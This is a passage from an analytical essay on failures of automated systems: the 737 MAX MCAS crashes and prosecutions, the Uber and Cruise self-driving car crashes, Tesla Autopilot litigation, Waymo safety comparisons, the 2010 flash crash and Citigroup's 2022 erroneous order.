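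The milder rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted trim, correct it and follow a procedure they knew by heart. According to the House report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, federal guidelines are based on a response within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in that time, less than half its full travel.

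Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". According to company documents, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast after so long a delay. Fortune (2020) quotes an employee's email from that November: "The reaction time was long." Boeing did not give the result to the FAA, airlines or their pilots.

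Ten seconds is an approximate limit, because the consequences of a delay depend on speed and altitude, and Boeing later redesigned the system. The Ethiopian captain began to correct the first activation about 12 seconds after it started, and the aircraft flew for several more minutes. But a test pilot had needed more than twice the assumed time, so there was good reason to doubt that airline crews would respond faster.

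Those crews also faced a harder problem than Boeing's test pilots had. Boeing simulated a false activation by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots had no shaking column and no conflicting airspeeds or altitudes to interpret. Boeing reassessed the more powerful version of MCAS in a simulator in 2016 and kept the rating at "major".

### Whether trained pilots should have coped

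According to Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* (2019), Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and use a long-established procedure. The procedure, which requires no knowledge of MCAS, is for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it should not. Pilots hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand.

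The best evidence for Boeing's position is the Lion Air flight that landed safely. Its crew also had no description of MCAS and no working sensor alert, but they used the procedure to recover. The Ethiopian crew also had the FAA's directive. They left the engines close to take-off power, so the aircraft sped up and became harder to trim by hand.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser from its continuous movement, but MCAS stopped after about nine seconds, or as soon as a pilot used the trim switches, and then started again after a pause. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because speed trim turns it in normal flight. Indonesia's investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might have mistaken its movements for speed trim.

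NTSB investigators compared the three flights and found that each crew reacted differently, but none began the runaway-stabiliser procedure when MCAS first activated. They blamed the combination of alerts, which increased the crews' workload and made it harder to tell which procedure to use first. They saw a similar problem in the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus in the Atlantic, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the underlying fault.

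The NTSB left the assessment of the pilots' performance to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. It argued that manufacturers should expect human error and limit the damage it can do. It recommended that safety assessments consider every alert a failure might trigger, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems that show crews what to do first.

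This argument is stronger than the claim that the procedure was impossible to follow, since one crew did follow it. That crew needed several activations to recognise the problem and then briefly switched the motor back on. A design that depends on the right response within seconds should work for nearly every crew, but only one of the three crews that met this fault survived. Blaming only the other two crews would put them in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are held responsible for a system they had little control over.

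### The redesign

Boeing announced three changes to the software. MCAS now operates only if both sensors agree, which should prevent most false activations. If a false reading still triggers it, it activates only once, so the trim does not build up. Its movement is also limited so that pilots can always raise the nose by pulling back on the control column.

The benefit of the comparison is easy to estimate. Suppose that each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high on any flight. A system that reads one sensor has the same chance of a false activation. If both sensors must read high, the chance falls to

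1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This holds only if the two faults are independent. Ice, or the same mistake in two repairs, could affect both sensors at once.

With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right, so it has to switch MCAS off. On the same assumption, that would happen on about one flight in 50,000. Losing MCAS for the rest of a flight matters little, because an airliner rarely reaches the angles at which it is needed. A function that an aircraft needs all the time would require a third sensor, so that the software could identify a faulty one by comparing it with the other two.

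Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, requiring a working alert for sensor disagreement and the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines.

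The prosecutors had not consulted the victims' families. In 2020 the department had told a representative of some of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it later apologised for this. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the failure to consult the families broke the law on crime victims' rights, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

The only person prosecuted was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. A jury in Texas acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the more powerful version and that he was a scapegoat. That defence was plausible, given how poorly even the chief project engineer understood MCAS. The case also shows how hard it can be to convict an individual of deception when the relevant knowledge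 is spread across a company.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* reports that in May 2024 the department found Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the department asked the judge to dismiss the charge. Boeing committed $1.1 billion and promised further reforms.

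O'Connor granted the request in November 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he found the families' objections compelling but concluded that he could not refuse just because he disagreed about what served the public interest. The department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families actively supported the deal.

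Other families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their case on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, leaving nothing to challenge. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement in a video call, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

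Boeing therefore did not face a criminal trial. Even a conviction would not have settled whether an aircraft should rely on one sensor, because the charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA.

### Damages

Boeing settled most of the families' civil claims on undisclosed terms. In the Ethiopian cases it accepted liability, so juries had to decide only how much it should pay. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August another jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

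His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the appeal against the dismissal of the criminal charge. Her lawyer said she wanted accountability from a jury instead of money directly from Boeing. In August she heard the company admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash for the first time in a public courtroom, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). That admission is hard to reconcile with Boeing's earlier emphasis on what the pilots should have done.

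Investors have also sued Boeing, alleging that it concealed safety problems with the MAX. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*, in July 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had let them sue as a group, because neither the investors nor the lower court had met the legal standard for a class action.

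## Automated cars: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Unlike MCAS, which acted on a false reading from one sensor, the automated cars in two crashes had working sensors that detected the person in the road, but their software handled the readings badly. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in automatic mode with an operator behind the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The taxi was empty, and the staff who could assist it remotely were in Arizona.

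### How Uber's software predicted movement

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo sport utility vehicle, with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that class. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane.

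The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they were crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was crossing at night where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's records:

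| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
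| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the pause ends and a warning sounds |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the earlier positions that showed she was walking across the road. With only one position, it could not calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record a second position, its prediction was still wrong, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's.

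Her earlier positions would have indicated the danger. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median, and based on the road's dimensions, the car's lane began about 33 feet from it. At a walking speed of 5 feet a second, she would have covered 28 feet in the 5.6 seconds before the car arrived, putting her 38 feet from the median and inside the car's lane.

### Why the Uber car did not brake in time

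The braking needed to stop before reaching a person depends on speed and distance:

deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 metres per second. To stop in time, it needed to decelerate at about 2.7 metres per second squared, which was below the limit of 7 that Uber had set in the software. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 8.4. The brakes could deliver about 9 on that road, but the software's limit prevented it from braking that hard.

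Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second whenever a situation called for harder braking than its limits allowed. The company was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

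When the braking delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision with the maximum braking it was allowed. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe, so it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Under the gas-alarm rule, a one-second check that begins 1.2 seconds before impact is hard to justify, because the delay is almost certain to do harm if the threat is real. The check was also unlikely to catch much, because the person meant to help with it did not know it had started.

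Removing the pause alone would not have slowed the car much, though, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed by at most ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 metres per second (about 8 mph). The car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph. The more serious mistake was failing to predict her path during the previous four seconds, when moderate braking would have been enough.

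The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber had disabled. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, ran a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

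Uber later solved the radar conflict, removed the pause and made the software keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. The new software also accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, it identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. By then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph and found no increase in false alarms at those speeds.

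### The operator in Tempe

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the radar first detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the force of the impact. But Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before the crash and did not look up for five seconds. Her phone was there, and records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no one had interacted with it near the time of the crash.

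Uber had made Vasquez's task harder. Until autumn 2017 it had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software performed. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed Vasquez during her shifts, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Uber had reason to review them, because in the ten or so months to February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

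The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It also treated prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

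### San Francisco: the first impact

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of its crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports together, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel also represented GM and wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions.

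The Cruise car and a Nissan driven by a person had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a woman entered the far crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

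The Cruise software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with its own planned path, but did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and within a second of that first impact the software's tracking of her became intermittent. The Cruise car started to brake only 0.25 seconds before it hit her, when the software detected an occupied space ahead, and it struck her at 18.6 mph.

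Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact if it had issued a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about when the woman landed in its lane. The firm concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. People need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and then more than a second to brake.

That comparison is fair, but it leaves out that the software did not need two seconds to react. The last moment to brake came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Exponent wrote that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures.

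Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also objects to the choice of starting point. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had slowed down, it would have been further back when she fell.

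### Why the Cruise car moved again

After a collision, an automated car must either stay where it is or move out of traffic. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of another crash. Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second collision or block an ambulance. Cruise had faced heavy criticism in San Francisco over stranded cars that blocked streets and emergency crews. In its recall notice, Cruise said that a car's response to a collision depended on what it had hit, how severe the collision seemed and which part of the car was involved.

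The last of these was wrong in the San Francisco crash. The software worked out the location of the impact using tracking data from the final moments before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and pulled the car over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

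The classification of the person was decisive in Tempe but made no difference to the car's response in San Francisco. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so the car would have pulled over even if the software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule was meant to take it, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. With a correct map, the car would have counted as pulled over.

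The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras recorded the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault in the car's movement. Without the wheel slip and the fault it triggered, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

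The pull-over rule was based on the assumption that the main danger after a crash comes from other traffic. That assumption is wrong when someone is under the car, where its sensors also have the least coverage. The rule then used data from just before the impact, when tracking was worst.

The software had very little time to act in the first collision, but it faced no comparable deadline once the car had stopped. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting for them to check would mainly have meant blocking a lane, while moving wrongly could kill someone. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind after any detected collision.

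Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

### What Cruise left out of its reports

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that some of them briefed officials that day. In meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Its managers had decided to let the "video speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The San Francisco police and fire departments saw it clearly and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

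Journalists saw only a shorter clip that ended before the dragging. Early news reports had left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders had focused on correcting those reports.

Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA. This was worse, because no connection problem could explain the omission. Quinn Emanuel partly blamed poor supervision of the paralegal who filed the reports. But Koopman notes that internal messages show two senior employees, one of them a lawyer, approving a draft of the first report that did not mention the dragging.

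Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, and instead blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The law firm did not interview any of the regulators, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on Cruise's staff and documents.

Cruise reported that the DMV had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

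### The penalties in Tempe and San Francisco

An Arizona county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime over Herzberg's death. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. She had no control over the software's predictions or the disabled emergency brakes, but she could have braked at any moment, and watching the road was her job. The prosecution is harder to defend as a complete response, because Uber could have foreseen her inattention and had the equipment to detect it.

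Nobody was behind the wheel of the Cruise car in San Francisco, so there was no equivalent person to charge. The Nissan's driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise was penalized mostly for how it reported the crash. In 2024, California's utilities regulator approved a settlement that included a $112,500 penalty. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000 to defer prosecution. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million or more that Cruise reportedly agreed to pay the injured woman. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

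A practical reason to penalise omissions is that regulators depend on companies for most of the data about a driverless crash, and without an honest report they cannot tell whether the remaining cars are safe. But penalising omissions does not settle whether a company should answer for the design itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses this by making a company legally responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives.

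### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 an American jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, the car's manufacturer. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

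Tesla blamed McGee alone, since he was looking away and pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep their attention on driving. Jurors found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. They put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

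The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It reports that business groups told the court in July 2026 that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the losses. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *Benavides v. Telsa,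 Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify any punishment.

The business groups have a point that a jury is poorly placed to write technical standards for a whole industry. But it is reasonable to expect a carmaker that knows drivers stop paying attention to design for it, as the NTSB expected of Uber. Dividing fault also lets a jury hold the company liable without treating McGee as blameless. Criminal law cannot divide guilt by percentages, so Vasquez's conviction did not establish how much of the fault in Tempe was Uber's.

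### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Two crashes are weak evidence of how often driverless cars hurt people. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind.

Quinn Emanuel's report describes the October 2023 crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. But *Safety analysis of two Cruise robotaxi* (2023) describes an August case in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph and an ambulance took the person away. Counting that case doubles the injury rate. Even a count of one would have been weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that injured three pedestrians on average over that distance would still have about a one in five chance of recording no more than one.

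The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company reported 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over the 127 million driverless miles it had recorded by September 2025.

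Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons, and the choice of benchmark affects the result. People often fail to report minor crashes to the police, so researchers estimate how many are missing from the human figures, while Waymo must report its own. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which seldom go unrecorded. As another check, a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than expected from human drivers.

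The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat in some respects, because the human figures include drunk, tired and speeding drivers, and many cars too old to have automatic emergency braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But the average driver may be the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since robotaxis would replace trips by those drivers. Waymo has also chosen where and when to operate, so its results may not apply to snowy roads, and they may not apply to another company's software.

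Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. If people cause r deaths per mile, the distance is

−ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to about 275 million miles. Cars exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have about a one in four chance of killing nobody over 127 million miles.

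Injury counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt no one. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. An automated fleet can also injure fewer people overall while making mistakes that few human drivers would make. Exponent doubted that a human driver could have avoided hitting the woman in San Francisco, but it concluded that an alert driver would not have driven on afterwards without finding out what had happened.

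## Financial trading: the 2010 flash crash and Citigroup's 2022 order

On 6 May 2010 a computer program sold American stock futures without using available price information to set its pace, and the market fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell about $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader then dismissed a warning window that showed only the first 18 of its 711 messages. Citigroup's software had most of the information it needed, but a badly designed screen hid much of it from the trader.

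### The selling program of 6 May 2010

The program sold E-Minis, futures contracts that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 share index (Rooney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their joint findings to 30 September 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited text of the summary.

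Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2.30 p.m. the value of standing orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company. According to MarketWatch, many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

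An investor with such a large order can give it to a broker, enter the sales manually or use a program. According to the CFTC, choosing a program takes only a few clicks on a drop-down menu. The fund company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least the same size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

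### How rising volume makes the program sell faster

The program's rule was roughly

sales in the next minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in this minute

If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If volume doubles, the program sells 3,600. Selling faster is reasonable if the extra volume comes from new buyers, but it might also come from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

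The program's own sales add to the volume too. Suppose other business amounts to 20,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each contract they get from the program k times within the minute. Then

next sales = 0.09 × (20,000 + (1 + k) × current sales)

With no reselling, the program settles at just under 2,000 contracts a minute. If k is 5, it sells 1,800, 2,772 and 3,297 contracts in successive minutes and levels off at about 3,900 a minute. If k is more than about 10, sales never level off, because each contract sold causes the program to sell more than one extra contract a minute later.

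Something like this reselling did happen. Shortly after 2.45 p.m., high-frequency traders, firms whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. This was about half the total volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

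A computer can read a price as quickly as a volume, so time pressure doesn't explain why the program didn't use price, just as it didn't explain the unused sensor on the 737 MAX. With a price limit, however, the program would stop selling if the market kept falling, leaving the investor exposed to the losses it wanted to avoid. A cap on sales per minute would have reduced the danger without stopping the sale. About 13 minutes also passed between the program's start and the market's low, so a person watching the price would have had time to slow the program down.

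### How much of the crash the program caused

The regulators treated the program as the trigger in a market already under stress. Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Sellers changing their longer-term holdings, including the fund company, sold more than 80,000 in total, while buyers of the same kind bought about 50,000. Without the program, those sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, slightly less than the buyers bought. This subtraction probably overstates the program's effect, since some of those buyers came in only because prices had dropped.

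There are good reasons to blame the program less. By design, it accounted for only about 9 per cent of trading. It also sold faster after the market's low than before it. While prices were rising, it sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, at some 6,700 a minute compared with 2,700 before the low. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to sink the market when buyers were willing to hold what they bought. High-frequency traders had made the fall steeper by selling about 2,000 contracts between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. to reduce their own holdings.

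In 2015 American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders mattered that afternoon. The program probably did trigger the crash in an already fragile market, though the same sale spread over five hours might have gone almost unnoticed.

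### Trading pauses

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and soon began to recover.

Pauses at individual firms, by contrast, left some shares with almost no buyers. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop after extreme price moves so that staff could check whether the data was wrong. This was sensible for each firm, but many withdrew at once. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids far below the real price, which dealers posted because the rules required them always to quote a price. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

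A pause across the whole market avoids this problem because nobody can sell while the buyers are absent. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. The SEC also banned stub quotes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. Price bands, which block trades outside a set range, later replaced the single-share pauses.

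### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's mistake. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning of the mistake almost minute by minute.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to offset a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system, which had one field for its value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

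The trader checked the value, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The price feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. An empty field or an error message would have been safer than a made-up price.

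At 8.56 a.m. the warning window appeared, with 711 messages. It showed only 18 lines at a time, and the system let traders proceed without scrolling through the rest. Reading all 711 at two seconds a line would have taken almost 24 minutes, and even then the trader might not have found the mistake. The warning about the basket's total size was at the very bottom, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), and it gave no figure because the price feed had failed. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

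The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final confirmation box then showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so hidden information cannot explain the whole error. Habit may explain some of it. After a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader on the desk had said that the warning window often appeared because of data and price problems. Alarms that sound too often cause the same problem in hospitals.

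An algorithm then divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the day. Automatic controls stopped most of them at one stage or another:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Limits in the order system cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
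| No control had suspended them when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 9.10 a.m. These sales were 0.3 per cent of the mistaken order but about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

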